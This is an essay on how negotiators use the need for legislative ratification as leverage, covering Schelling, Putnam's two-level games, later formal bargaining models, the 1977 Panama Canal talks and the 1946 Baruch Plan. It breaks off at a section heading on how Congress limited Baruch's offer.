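# Citing the legislature: domestic ratification as bargaining leverage in negotiations over technology control

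## How a domestic veto can become a bargaining advantage

The officials who negotiate an international agreement often can't put it into effect on their own. A president may need a senate vote, a prime minister may need a coalition partner's consent, and a foreign minister may need the cooperation of the agencies that would carry it out. The same is true of agreements on dangerous technology, from the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy (the Baruch Plan) to any future treaty on artificial intelligence.

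Bargaining theorists have argued since the 1950s that a negotiator with less freedom sometimes gets more. A negotiator who needs legislative approval commonly uses this tactic by saying, "My legislature would never accept that." The need for approval can also be a handicap, because a negotiator who cannot promise that a deal will take effect has less to offer, and negotiators usually ask for as much authority as they can get.

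### Schelling's house buyer

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the argument its classic form. He studied the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other, and set aside the search for improvements that benefit both. Any price between the lowest a seller would take and the highest a buyer would pay is better for both than no sale. At any price in that range, at least one of them would have conceded more rather than lose the sale, and if each knows the other's limit, both know this. Logic alone does not determine the price. The sale goes through when one side concedes because it believes the other will not.

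In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If he merely says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in all, and he would rather walk away. Once the seller sees the bet, the only options are to accept $16,000 or keep the house. If the seller accepts, the buyer comes out $4,000 ahead. A $3,000 forfeit would be too small to hold the price at $16,000, because the buyer would still gain at any price under $17,000, and a seller who worked this out could hold out for nearly that much.

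Schelling called the example of a wager on a house price artificial, but a buyer acting for a board of directors is in the same position without a bet if the board has authorized no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Union leaders can bind themselves by raising their members' expectations. If they want a $2 wage and expect management to offer $1.60, they may persuade their members beforehand that the company can afford $2 and that any negotiator who accepts much less is incompetent. The leaders then could not settle for $1.60 even if they wanted to, and management can see that.

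Schelling's third case is the US government. When American officials have full discretion over, say, a tariff agreement, their partners may expect them to concede rather than let the talks fail. If a statute fixes the US position, and Congress plainly will not reconvene in time to change it, other governments can see that the officials' position is firm. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which reprinted the essay, Schelling (1960) used this point to argue against the maxim that negotiators need complete flexibility, since their power often rests on a "manifest inability to make concessions". Such a negotiator has tied hands, whether the law imposed the constraint or the negotiator arranged it. Political scientists later named the claim that tied hands bring better terms the Schelling conjecture, and have built formal models to find out when it holds.

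Schelling qualified this argument in several ways. The commitment has to be real or at least look real, and a limit is easiest to prove when it exists. The other side has to see and understand the commitment; otherwise the negotiator has given up flexibility for nothing. Even then, neither party may know how strong the commitment is. Both sides may be able to use this tactic, though seldom equally well, since public opinion can bind a democratic government and a totalitarian one to different degrees. A negotiator may also commit to something the other side cannot accept. Schelling imagined two people bargaining over a sale by letter, each of whom signs a binding final offer before the other's arrives. If the offers are incompatible, there is no sale, although both wanted one.

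The other side can counter such a commitment. The seller can offer the third party who holds the bet a small sum to release the buyer, pointing out that the seller will otherwise accept $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Embassies do something similar when they lobby another country's legislators. A party without a public of its own can insist on secret talks, so that its counterpart has no audience to make a commitment to. It can also help its opponent reinterpret the commitment and concede without embarrassment. This help can be valuable because a negotiator who concedes after declaring concession impossible may expose the declaration as a fraud, and Schelling noted that the adversary will then doubt the next one.

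### Putnam's two tables

In Schelling's example, Congress has already legislated. More often, a legislature votes after the negotiators have finished, and during the talks none of them knows for certain what it will accept. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described this situation as a two-level game, with each national leader playing at both levels at once. At Level I, the leader bargains with foreign counterparts. Level II consists of the legislators, agencies, interest groups and others at home who must accept the result.

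Putnam used "ratification" for any decision at Level II, formal or informal, that an agreement needs before it can take effect. Examples include a vote of the US Senate and labor unions' cooperation with an austerity program that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. The process need not be democratic, and Putnam cited the Japanese military's special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Both countries have to approve the identical agreement, so an amendment by either one reopens the talks. The ratifiers must therefore choose between the deal before them and no deal, even if they would prefer a different deal.

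A country's win-set is the set of all agreements its ratifiers would approve. Two countries can reach a ratified agreement only if their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. But a negotiator with a large win-set has room to make concessions, and the other side can push for them.

A scale from 0 to 100 shows both effects, where the number is country Y's share of the gains and country X gets the rest. X's ratifiers will approve anything up to 60, and Y's ratifiers insist on at least 40. Any deal from 40 to 60 can pass in both countries, and if the negotiators split the difference, they settle at 50. Now Y changes its rules to require a larger majority, which raises its minimum to 55. The range shrinks to 55 to 60, so Y's worst possible deal is now better than the old midpoint. X's only alternative is to refuse a deal that it still prefers to none. If Y then requires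 unanimity and its minimum rises to 65, above X's limit of 60, the win-sets no longer overlap and both countries get nothing.

Y could end up there without being reckless. If it believed that X could go to 70, setting a minimum of 65 would have seemed like a good tactic. Putnam thought such misjudgments were common. He cited earlier research on international crises, which found that governments seldom tried to assess each other's internal politics and did badly when they tried.

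### What makes a win-set large or small

The less ratifiers lose if there is no agreement, the more deals they will turn down. Putnam expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer international agreements than small trading nations and to drive harder bargains in those they do make. The costs of failing to agree also fall unevenly within a country, and publicity can draw in groups that have little to lose. He thought this had happened in the Panama Canal negotiations, where public attention seems to have reduced both governments' flexibility.

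Institutions also affect the size of the win-set. A two-thirds rule almost certainly leaves a smaller win-set than a simple majority. Strong party discipline enlarges it, because a leader can count on more votes for a wider range of deals. Strength at home can therefore weaken a government's bargaining position. A dictator who has little trouble getting an agreement through at home cannot plausibly say that domestic opposition forbids a concession.

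Negotiators can also widen or narrow their own win-sets. They can widen them by trading favors for marginal votes or drawing on a leader's popularity. They can narrow them by rallying public opinion against compromise, as Schelling's union leaders do, to look immovable to foreign governments, but that opinion may not subside when they need support for a compromise. Preparing the public for concessions risks weakening their bargaining position, since foreign governments will notice.

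The legislature's value as leverage also depends on what the ratifiers disagree about. On some issues, they all want more of the same thing. No American senator, for example, was likely to complain that an arms treaty cut Soviet forces too deeply. Ratifiers disagree only about how much to demand at the risk of getting no treaty, and each concession the negotiator wins makes ratification more likely. Putnam called these issues homogeneous, and on them a negotiator can point to the hawks at home and ask for more.

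On heterogeneous issues, ratifiers want a deal changed in opposite ways. Some Americans opposed the Versailles Treaty of 1919 because it was too harsh on the defeated powers, others because it was too lenient, so harsher terms would have won some votes and lost others. Such division can even increase the number of deals that could be ratified, as an example from Putnam shows. Suppose 45 percent of ratifiers want deal A and prefer no agreement to deal B, another 45 percent want B and prefer no agreement to A, and the last 10 percent prefer B but would accept A. Against no agreement, each deal gets 55 percent. If instead 90 percent want A and refuse B, with the same 10 percent as before, only A can pass. A negotiator from the divided country who says "my parliament would never accept B" is wrong, and a counterpart who has counted the votes will know it and may also have allies in the parliament.

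### Promises that fail at home

A small win-set also raises the risk that a leader will fail to keep a promise because ratification fails. Putnam called this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so. Theories of cooperation usually focus on the voluntary kind. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, US negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them. Congress did not approve the change, so the other countries lost what they had bargained for, whatever the negotiators had intended.

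From outside, voluntary and involuntary defection can look alike, and a leader who has changed his mind has an incentive to blame the legislature. Sometimes the leader is the obstacle. Putnam cited evidence that perhaps 80 percent of the Senate would have approved the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations. Britain and France were ready to accept those reservations, but President Woodrow Wilson was not.

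A partner who fears involuntary defection will concede less in return for a promise. If a deal would be worth 100 to the partner, but the partner sees a 70 percent chance of ratification, the promise is worth 70, or less if the partner has to act first. Putnam concluded that the partner will ask for extra compensation, and may exaggerate its doubts to get more. A negotiator who complains too convincingly about the legislature can therefore make his own offer less valuable to the partner.

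The negotiator needs the other side to believe both that the deal on the table is sure to pass and that anything slightly worse for his own country is sure to fail. Putnam called a win-set with this shape "kinky", though "kinked" is plainer. On the line above, Y would want X to believe that Y's parliament will ratify 57 but not 56.

President Jimmy Carter did something similar before the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany wanted the United States to decontrol domestic oil prices to reduce its oil imports. Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn and then discussed his political difficulties at length with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt. By Putnam's account, he persuaded Schmidt that immediate decontrol was politically impossible but that decontrol by 1981 was possible. Carter then carried it out. Putnam also mentioned the cruder method of submitting a trial agreement for ratification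 and letting it fail.

### The Panama Canal talks, 1977

The United States had controlled the Panama Canal under a 1903 treaty, and the year before Bonn, the Carter administration negotiated its return to Panama. Putnam used these talks to illustrate the tactic. The US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that a new treaty had to be acceptable to at least sixty-seven senators, two-thirds of the Senate, and Carter wrote to Panama's leader, General Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten ratification.

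Records from that summer show negotiators applying the warning to money. Panama had first asked for $300 million a year and a down payment of $1 billion. In June 1977, Sol Linowitz, one of the two chief US negotiators, described the American reply in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files*. US officials had told the Panamanians, both in Washington and at a meeting in Grenada, that Congress would never approve very large payments that the canal's tolls could not cover. This limit was based on the source of the money rather than a dollar figure, which would have been easier to haggle over. Schelling had observed that commitments hold better when they rest on a principle than on a number. The limit also made one boundary of the win-set visible, since Congress would accept payments from tolls but not from other sources.

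*Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* reports that by late July Panama had lowered its demands to $150 million a year and $460 million at the start. Days later, Bunker and Linowitz (1977) told Carter in *Memorandum From Ambassador at Large (Bunker) and Panama Canal Treaty Co-Negotiator (Linowitz)* that the Panamanians had "abandoned their excessive demands". They recommended some concessions in return, including an adjustment for inflation, and Carter agreed. *Letter From President Carter to the Members of the United States Congress* gives the final terms, under which all payments would still come from canal revenues. Panama would receive 30 cents per ton of shipping, $10 million a year, and up to $10 million more in years when the canal earned enough. Loans and credits were kept out of the treaty, and the United States pledged only its best efforts to provide them.

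The constraint was real. In the same memorandum, which the Panamanians were not meant to see, Linowitz wrote that payments beyond canal earnings would risk rejection by the Senate. A September 1977 poll, reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the 1978 Debate Over the Panama Canal Treaties*, found that 23 percent of Americans favored the treaties and 50 percent opposed them. The Senate approved them the following spring by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than the minimum.

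It is harder to say how much of Panama's retreat the Senate explains. Torrijos needed a treaty for his country's economy, as Linowitz also noted, so failure would have hurt him badly. In July, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* drew Carter's attention to an intelligence report suggesting that Torrijos was already ready to conclude an agreement. Torrijos also had his own Level II. Officers of his National Guard thought he had conceded too much, and Linowitz believed he feared that a disappointing treaty might bring him down. Panama may also have padded its opening demands. The episode fits the theory but doesn't prove that the need for sixty-seven Senate votes lowered Panama's price.

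### US routes to approval

American negotiators could cite sixty-seven senators because they were negotiating a treaty, which under the US Constitution needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Signing a treaty does not complete the process. The State Department's pamphlet *Panama Canal* explained to the public in 1977 that the two governments exchange instruments of ratification only after the Senate has voted its approval. Because thirty-four senators can block any treaty, the warning that the Senate might reject one is believable, but foreign governments are also wary of the bargain.

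Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it commonly does for trade. This threshold is lower, but it gives the House of Representatives a say. After the failure over the American Selling Price, Congress passed a trade act in 1974 that guaranteed a straight vote for or against a finished agreement. Putnam read this as an attempt to reassure partners who had come to fear changes after the talks ended. The act reduced the risk of involuntary defection, but it also weakened the negotiators' excuse for refusing a concession.

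A president can also make an executive agreement, an international commitment that does not require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If the agreement rests on powers the president already holds, Congress does not have to vote at all. A president who plans to use this route can hardly argue that the Senate will refuse, and if a president does argue this, the other side may respond by proposing an executive agreement. The argument keeps some force if the agreement requires new money or a change in the law, because Congress must then act before the United States can deliver, which makes it a ratifier in Putnam's broad sense.

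## When a constraint helps and when it hurts: the formal models

Schelling and Putnam described how a domestic constraint can raise a negotiator's share but can also leave her with no deal. Political scientists have since built formal models to find out which effect is stronger. In each model, they specify who makes offers, what each person knows and what happens after a refusal, then work out what people pursuing their own interests would do. The results conflict in places, mostly because the models differ in what they assume negotiators know about the ratifiers and in whether they allow talks to resume after a rejection.

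### Negotiators who misjudge their own legislature

Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, turned Putnam's two-level game into a formal model and distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. In the first case, the two governments are unsure about each other, but everyone at home knows what the ratifiers will accept. The constraint may or may not bring better terms, but it does not endanger ratification, because a negotiator who knows the limit has no reason to sign anything beyond it. In the second, people at home are also unsure what the ratifiers will accept, so a signed deal can fail ratification. Even then, Iida found that a constrained negotiator may do better on average than an unconstrained one.

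Suppose a negotiator who needs no approval would get 50 out of 100 for certain. Needing the legislature's approval raises her share to 60 if the deal passes, but brings a 15 percent chance of rejection, which would leave her with nothing. Her average share is then 51, so the constraint helps. If the chance of rejection rises to 20 percent, her average falls to 48, and she would do better without the constraint. She breaks even when the chance of rejection is one in six.

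A government can misjudge what its own legislature will ratify, and Kibris (2010), in *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure*, gives the example of Turkey. On March 1, 2003, the Turkish parliament voted down an agreement to let the United States send 62,000 troops through the country to open a northern front against Iraq. Ships carrying 35,000 American soldiers were already waiting off the coast. A month earlier, parliament had voted to let in an American advance party to modernize ports and airports, and the head of the Turkish negotiating team later wrote that this vote had misled both governments. Kibris also cites the sociologist Peter Evans, who found no evidence in a set of case studies that negotiators judged their own domestic politics much better than their counterparts did.

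A leader could ask legislators which deals they would ratify, but Kibris's model shows why the answer may be worthless. In the model, possible policies lie on a line. The foreign government wants −1, the executive at home wants 0, and the status quo is 1. The legislator with the deciding vote has an ideal policy somewhere between 0 and 1, and only she knows where. She will vote for any deal that is at least as close to her ideal as the status quo is.

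If the legislator's ideal is 0.7, she will accept anything from 0.4 up. If she admits this, the negotiators will sign at 0.4. If she says her ideal is 0.85, they will sign at 0.7, her true ideal. Every legislator whose ideal is above 0.5 has a similar reason to exaggerate, and the negotiators know it. Kibris proves that in this model no message from the legislator conveys any information, so the negotiators have to guess what she will accept.

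An executive who cares only about the average result will sign a deal at 0, her own ideal. If the legislator's position is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that deal has an even chance of passing. A more cautious executive signs closer to the status quo. If her dissatisfaction grows with the square of the outcome's distance from her ideal, she signs at 0.2, and the chance of passage rises to 60 percent. Caution usually gets a bargainer worse terms, but in this model a hawkish legislature prefers a cautious executive.

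The result depends on legislators losing nothing by talking. They can also hold hearings, pass resolutions or take straw votes, which burden them somewhat. Kibris doubts that this burden is much lighter for a hawk than for a moderate, and if it isn't, these actions can't show which of the two a legislator is.

### Constraints on both sides

Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, pointed out that formal work on the Schelling conjecture had generally constrained only one negotiator. He modeled constraints on both and found that the conjecture holds in a modified form. If one negotiator has a high constraint and the other has a low or medium one, the highly constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the other gets a worse deal.

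Suppose two countries would split the gains 50–50 if neither legislature constrained them. If one country's legislature insists on at least 30, nothing changes, because that country would get more anyway. If the other legislature insists on 65, the split has to be 65–35, and the country with the weaker constraint gives up 15. If the first legislature had insisted on 40, there would be no deal. When the two constraints are about equally strong, the terms tend to be fairly even, because each constraint rules out the outcomes the other country would like best.

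Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining* (2024) models two groups that divide a fixed surplus and must each ratify the result by their own supermajority. In the model, a group's share rises with the majority it requires and does not depend on its size. By this logic, the US Senate's two-thirds rule should bring better terms than a simple majority would, and the number of senators should make no difference.

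Tarar's results change when the negotiators don't know how constrained the other side is. The outcome can then be the opposite of what the Schelling conjecture predicts. The talks can also drag on until both countries are worse off than if neither had a constraint. For example, if a deal loses a tenth of its value with each round of talks, a negotiator who holds out for two rounds to get 60 ends up with the equivalent of 48.6, less than the 50 she could have had at the start. Tarar found that this uncertainty can cancel the advantage of a high constraint, but does not always do so.

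### Legislatures that hold out for a better deal

Most early models followed Putnam in assuming that ratifiers can choose only between the proposed deal and the status quo. On that assumption, a legislature that would suffer badly without an agreement has no influence, because it will approve any deal the negotiators reach. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification* (2007), objected that rejection often reopens talks instead of ending them, as in many trade and peace negotiations. A legislature that expects a second chance may reject a good deal to get a better one.

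His model builds on a standard account of bargaining by alternating offers, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two sides, A and B, divide something worth 1. A proposes a split, and B either accepts it or waits a round and proposes another. They take turns until they agree. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a discount factor, δ, so if δ is 0.9, a deal next round is worth 90 percent of the same deal now.

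A does best by offering B just enough that B gains nothing by waiting. If the two sides are equally patient and the proposer's share is x, B could get x by waiting to propose, which is worth δx today. A therefore keeps 1 − δx. Since this must equal x, the proposer's share is 1/(1+δ). At δ = 0.9, the side that proposes first gets 0.526, the other gets 0.474, and they agree immediately.

Humphreys added a ratifier who votes on any deal the negotiators reach. If she rejects it, bargaining continues. He assumed that she prefers every possible deal to none, which removes the usual source of her influence. She then affects the outcome only if she would rather reject one negotiator's offer and wait for the other's, in which case the first negotiator has to offer more. In the ordinary case, the negotiator whose proposals she prefers does better no matter who proposes, and the other does worse. If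 legislatures usually prefer their own government's proposals, this supports the Schelling conjecture even where nobody believes that the legislature would be content without a deal.

The effect can be large. In one example, two negotiators, A and B, divide a dollar, both with a discount factor of 0.9, and a ratifier on B's side receives 1 percent of whatever B gets. If the ratifier is no more patient than B, she changes nothing. If her discount factor is 0.95, A's opening offer to B has to rise from 47 cents to about 66, because a more patient ratifier loses less by waiting. A is in effect bargaining with the ratifier, and B benefits. But if the ratifier has no stake in B's share, she gains nothing by holding out and has no influence.

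Humphreys also distinguished useful from harmful disagreement at home. When the negotiators are arguing over, say, how many inspections to allow, each benefits from a ratifier who is more extreme than he is on that question. A negotiator is hurt when his ratifier disagrees with him about something the two negotiators agree on, because the other government can then win the ratifier's vote with a concession on that issue, which is worth nothing to the negotiator.

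In one of Humphreys's examples, the ratifier makes both negotiators worse off. The negotiators, A and B, must settle two issues, each at a value from 0 to 1. A wants the first at 1 and the second at 0, while B wants both at 0. Each is so impatient that it would accept the other's favorite deal rather than wait. When B proposes, it asks for both issues at 0, and A agrees. On Humphreys's scale, this deal is worth 9 to A and 10 to B.

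Now a patient ratifier who wants both issues at 1 has to approve the deal. She would reject B's proposal and wait for A's, so B has to make concessions to her. B makes most of them on the second issue, which matters a great deal to A and where B loses little by conceding. The new deal is worth 8.3 to A and 9.7 to B. Humphreys considered this an extreme case, which requires very impatient negotiators and few ways to divide the gains.

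Humphreys's analysis also explains some of the conflict among earlier results. In a 2005 model, Tarar found that domestic constraints can help a president but harm a prime minister. Humphreys showed that the harm arises because the legislators in that model have something to fall back on if they refuse to ratify. Without that fallback, they have no effect in the parliamentary case. So the same voting rule can have different effects depending on what legislators would lose without an agreement. Humphreys's own result has a similar limit, because holding out doesn't help legislators if they expect the other country to walk away after a rejection.

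### Public promises and their cost

A leader can also bind herself without a legislature by publicly promising a particular result before the talks begin, as Schelling's union leaders do. Political scientists call the penalty a leader faces at home for backing down from a public commitment an audience cost. They first used the idea mainly to study crises that might end in war.

Voters have no obvious reason to punish a leader for backing down, particularly if compromise was the sensible choice. Scholars have suggested that they do so because she has damaged the country's honor or credibility, or shown herself to be incompetent. *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises* (Ashworth and Ramsay 2019) derives the rule for punishing leaders that would serve citizens best. Under that rule, citizens always punish a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down. Whether they should also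 punish one who backs down when the alternative is war depends on the status quo and on how costly the war would be.

*Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar, 2005) applies audience costs to ordinary negotiations. Two leaders with the same discount factor δ make alternating offers to divide something worth 1. Before the talks, each may publicly promise to obtain a certain share. A leader who gets less than she promised incurs an audience cost proportional to the shortfall, at a rate φ1 for the first leader and φ2 for the second. With a rate of 0.5, falling short by 0.1 brings a penalty of 0.05 on top of the lost share. With a rate of zero, she can break the promise without penalty.

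The leader does best by promising the share she would get when it is her turn to propose. A smaller promise would waste some leverage, and although a larger one would win slightly better terms, the penalty for breaking it would outweigh the gain.

Call the first leader's share when she proposes x, and the second leader's share when he proposes y. These are also their promises. When the first leader proposes, the second is left with 1 − x, which falls short of his promise by y − (1 − x). He accepts if this is as good for him as waiting to propose:

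(1 − x) − φ2[y − (1 − x)] = δy

The first leader's condition is the same with the roles reversed:

(1 − y) − φ1[x − (1 − y)] = δx

Solving the two equations gives the share of the first leader when she proposes first:

x = (1 + φ1) / (1 + δ + φ1 + φ2)

When both audience-cost rates are zero, the leader who makes the first offer gets Rubinstein's share, 1/(1+δ). Her own audience cost raises her share because the other leader has to compensate her for breaking her promise, while the other leader's audience cost lowers it.

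The table gives results for δ = 0.9. In the last two columns, each leader has an even chance of proposing first, and the payoffs include any audience cost.

| Who makes a promise | First leader's share when she proposes first | First leader's expected payoff | Second leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Only the first (φ1 = 0.5, φ2 = 0) | 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.396 |
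| Both (φ1 = φ2 = 0.5) | 0.517 | 0.491 | 0.491 |

A leader who makes a promise while the other stays silent gains a good deal. When both make promises, each promises to win a share of 0.517, and the two shares add up to more than there is to divide. The leader who proposes first keeps the promise. The other gets 0.483 and incurs an audience cost of 0.017, which benefits nobody. Each leader's expected payoff therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.491.

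This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by taking an action whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both take it than if neither does. Both would gain by agreeing to stay silent, but each would then be tempted to break the agreement.

The loss is small in this example, and it falls on both leaders only if their audience costs are similar. At δ = 0.9, both lose only if the lower rate is more than 90 percent of the higher. If the first leader's rate is 0.5 and the second's is 0.3, their expected payoffs are 0.528 and 0.457, so the first still gains. A government that would suffer much more than its counterpart for breaking a promise has good reason to make one in public.

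Leventoğlu and Tarar saw this dilemma as a reason for secret talks, which would spare both leaders the waste. A legislature that has to approve the result will still see it eventually, so secrecy removes the leverage negotiators get from public promises but not the leverage they get from the vote. Secrecy may also make the vote harder for them to predict.

The case for secrecy is stronger when a refusal could lead to war. Tarar and Leventoǧlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, showed that when both sides make public commitments to gain leverage, war can result even if each knows everything about the other. Each commitment raises the minimum a leader can accept, and there may then be no deal that meets both minimums. Leaders sometimes go further and declare that the thing in dispute, such as a piece of territory, cannot be divided. Tarar and Leventoǧlu noted that this too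 may be a tactic for extracting concessions, and that compromise may still be possible.

Mutual commitment can still lead to agreement. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, also started from Schelling's idea that commitment comes from the cost of conceding, and let the bargainers' demands determine how committed they are. In this model, bargainers who know each other well agree immediately, though delay is possible in other cases.

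Elections can complicate a hawk's bargaining advantage. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models voters who choose leaders based on what they expect them to do. The hawk's advantage can then lead the hawk to reject a deal that would benefit both countries, and in extreme cases to accept a worse deal than a dove would. When a leader pleads domestic politics, a foreign government therefore has to consider the leader's next election as well as the vote on the agreement.

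### Whether to believe the claim

Most of these models assume that the constraint, or at least its probability, is known. But in real talks, a negotiator says that her legislature would refuse, and her counterpart has to decide whether to believe her.

Suppose that half of all negotiators are truly bound by their legislatures, and the other half could get a softer deal approved. Those who are bound always say so, and the others bluff half the time. Out of 100 negotiators, 50 make the claim truthfully and 25 make it falsely. The claim is then true in 50 cases out of 75, so hearing it should raise the listener's belief from one half to two thirds. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, expresses the same calculation:

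P(bound | claim) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

If the unbound negotiators always bluff, all 100 make the claim and 50 of them are telling the truth. The listener has learned nothing.

An increase from one half to two thirds in the listener's estimate of the probability that a negotiator is bound can be enough to win a concession. Suppose the listener has 100 to divide and can make one final offer. The negotiator would accept 50 if she is unbound, but needs 80 if she is bound. If he offers 80, he is certain to keep 20. If he offers 50, he keeps 50 if she is unbound and gets nothing otherwise. When he thinks the chances are even, offering 50 gets him 25 on average, so he offers 50. Once he thinks there is a two-thirds chance that she is bound, offering 50 gets him less than 17 on average, so he does better to offer 80.

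But every unbound negotiator will want to make a claim that can turn 50 into 80. If there is no penalty for bluffing, they all make it, the listener goes back to even odds, and he stops conceding. This hurts the negotiators who were telling the truth, because they cannot accept 50 and their talks fail. Some penalty for bluffing makes the claim more informative. If an unbound negotiator loses 10 in reputation when she backs down and takes the 50, bluffing is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than one in four.

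The problem is no easier when many countries negotiate at once. In *Models of Multilateral Negotiations and Ratification*, Hug (2005) objected that existing models allowed for only two parties or a single issue, and so did not fit talks in the European Union or the World Trade Organization. In *The Limits of Information Revelation in Multilateral Negotiations*, Cope and Morrow modeled several issues at once using mechanism design, a method for working out how much information a set of rules could draw out of people who have reasons to hide it. They found that states will reveal how they want to trade one issue off against another, but not the minimum they need for ratification, so other negotiators cannot always tell whether a state needs a concession to ratify or would simply like it.

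A listener can check some of this independently, because the Senate's two-thirds rule and past votes are public. But the rule does not show what the sixty-seventh senator will accept. If Kibris is right, asking her may not help, because she too gains by sounding tougher than she is.

Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, showed that a public commitment is weaker evidence that a leader will fight when the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. The original argument for audience costs in crises was that a public threat is better evidence than a private remark, because a leader who is unwilling to fight will hesitate to risk the audience cost of bluffing. But when the stakes can be divided, a public commitment also brings a better offer, so a leader who would not fight has reason to copy one who would. Determined leaders can then show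 that they would fight only by committing to so much that no peaceful deal is left, which leads to war.

They also found that a moderate commitment can sometimes prevent war, for a different reason. When both kinds of leader make the commitment, the other side learns nothing about which kind it faces. But the commitment raises the lowest offer that a leader who does not want to fight will accept. Making a low offer then saves the other side less money or territory, so it becomes more willing to make the higher offer that either kind of leader would accept.

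Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, concludes that if the two sides must always avoid war, audience costs give leaders no incentive to reveal what they know, because all of them will make whichever claim brings the largest gain. Treaty talks rarely carry a threat of war, but the same reasoning probably applies to a breakdown in talks. If the other side will ensure a deal no matter what, a negotiator risks little by exaggerating what her legislature demands.

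### The price of ratification risk

A listener who does believe the claim has another problem, because a legislature that can reject softer terms may reject the final deal too. Suppose an agreement would be worth 10 to the partner if it takes effect, and a failed ratification would cost the partner 4. The loss might come from concessions already made or preparations already paid for, like the American ships waiting off Turkey. At a 90 percent chance of passage, the agreement is worth

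0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 8.6

At a 50 percent chance, it is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3

Each ten-point drop in the chance of passage lowers the agreement's expected value to the partner by 1.4. That value is negative when the chance is below about 29 percent. A partner with an alternative worth 5 would walk away if the chance were below about 64 percent.

The partner can ask for compensation instead, but the amount needed can be large. To make an agreement with even odds as attractive as the one with a 90 percent chance, the negotiator would have to raise its value to the partner from 10 to 21.2. The negotiator gives up less by reducing what the partner stands to lose. If the partner can wait until after the vote to carry out its side, it loses nothing if the vote fails, and the agreement with even odds is worth 5 to it instead of 3.

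Whether citing the legislature helps the negotiator depends on how it changes the partner's estimate of the chance of ratification. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to the partner if ratified and −4 if the vote fails, and the negotiator asks for a concession that would reduce the 10 to 9. If the partner believes that the current terms have a 50 percent chance and that the concession would raise it to 95 percent, conceding increases the agreement's expected value from 3 to 8.35. The partner should therefore agree, and this is the kinked win-set that Putnam described. But if the partner had thought the current terms had a 90 percent chance, and the negotiator's complaints persuade it that even the improved terms have only a 70 percent chance, the expected value falls from 8.6 to 5.1. A partner with an alternative worth 6 will then leave.

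## The Baruch Plan, 1946: did Baruch use Congress as leverage?

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up under a treaty that would have needed Senate approval. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the offer at the United Nations, had already promised senators in writing that he would agree to nothing without Congress. That promise limited his freedom to make concessions, a constraint that Schelling argued can strengthen a negotiator's position. Baruch could have told the Soviet delegates that the Senate would reject softer terms, but there is little evidence that he did. He defended his terms as necessary for safety, and President Harry Truman publicly endorsed all of them.

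### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for talks in the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Acheson brought in a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. Its members included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The two groups set out their plan in the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

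Most of the steps in producing atomic energy for peaceful use are also steps toward a bomb, and the consultants doubted that inspectors could police national plants well enough. They proposed that an international authority own or manage all the dangerous activities, beginning with uranium mining, and leave safer ones to national governments. Any dangerous plant run by anyone else would then be illegal, so its existence alone would be a warning. A government might still seize one of the authority's plants, but the consultants estimated that it would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give other countries time to respond.

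The report contained no penalties for violators. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, the report's drafters left them out on purpose because they did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

Truman appointed Baruch in March, and Baruch thought a warning was not enough. In his speech to the Commission on June 14, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces in full, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Under the UN Charter, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China can each veto such punishment in the Security Council. Baruch wanted no veto in atomic cases.

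The plan to give up American weapons by stages predated Baruch's appointment. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, traces it to Truman's first statements on atomic policy and to Acheson's committee. The committee's consultants wanted the stages to emerge in the negotiations. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, objected that the United States had sent most of its army home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large forces. He argued that giving up the American monopoly in one step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. The consultants reluctantly added a section on stages, and Baruch's speech was no more specific about the timetable than that section.

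Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, responded on June 19 by proposing the opposite sequence. Countries would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and a system of control would come afterward. He also rejected any weakening of the veto.

### How Congress limited the offer

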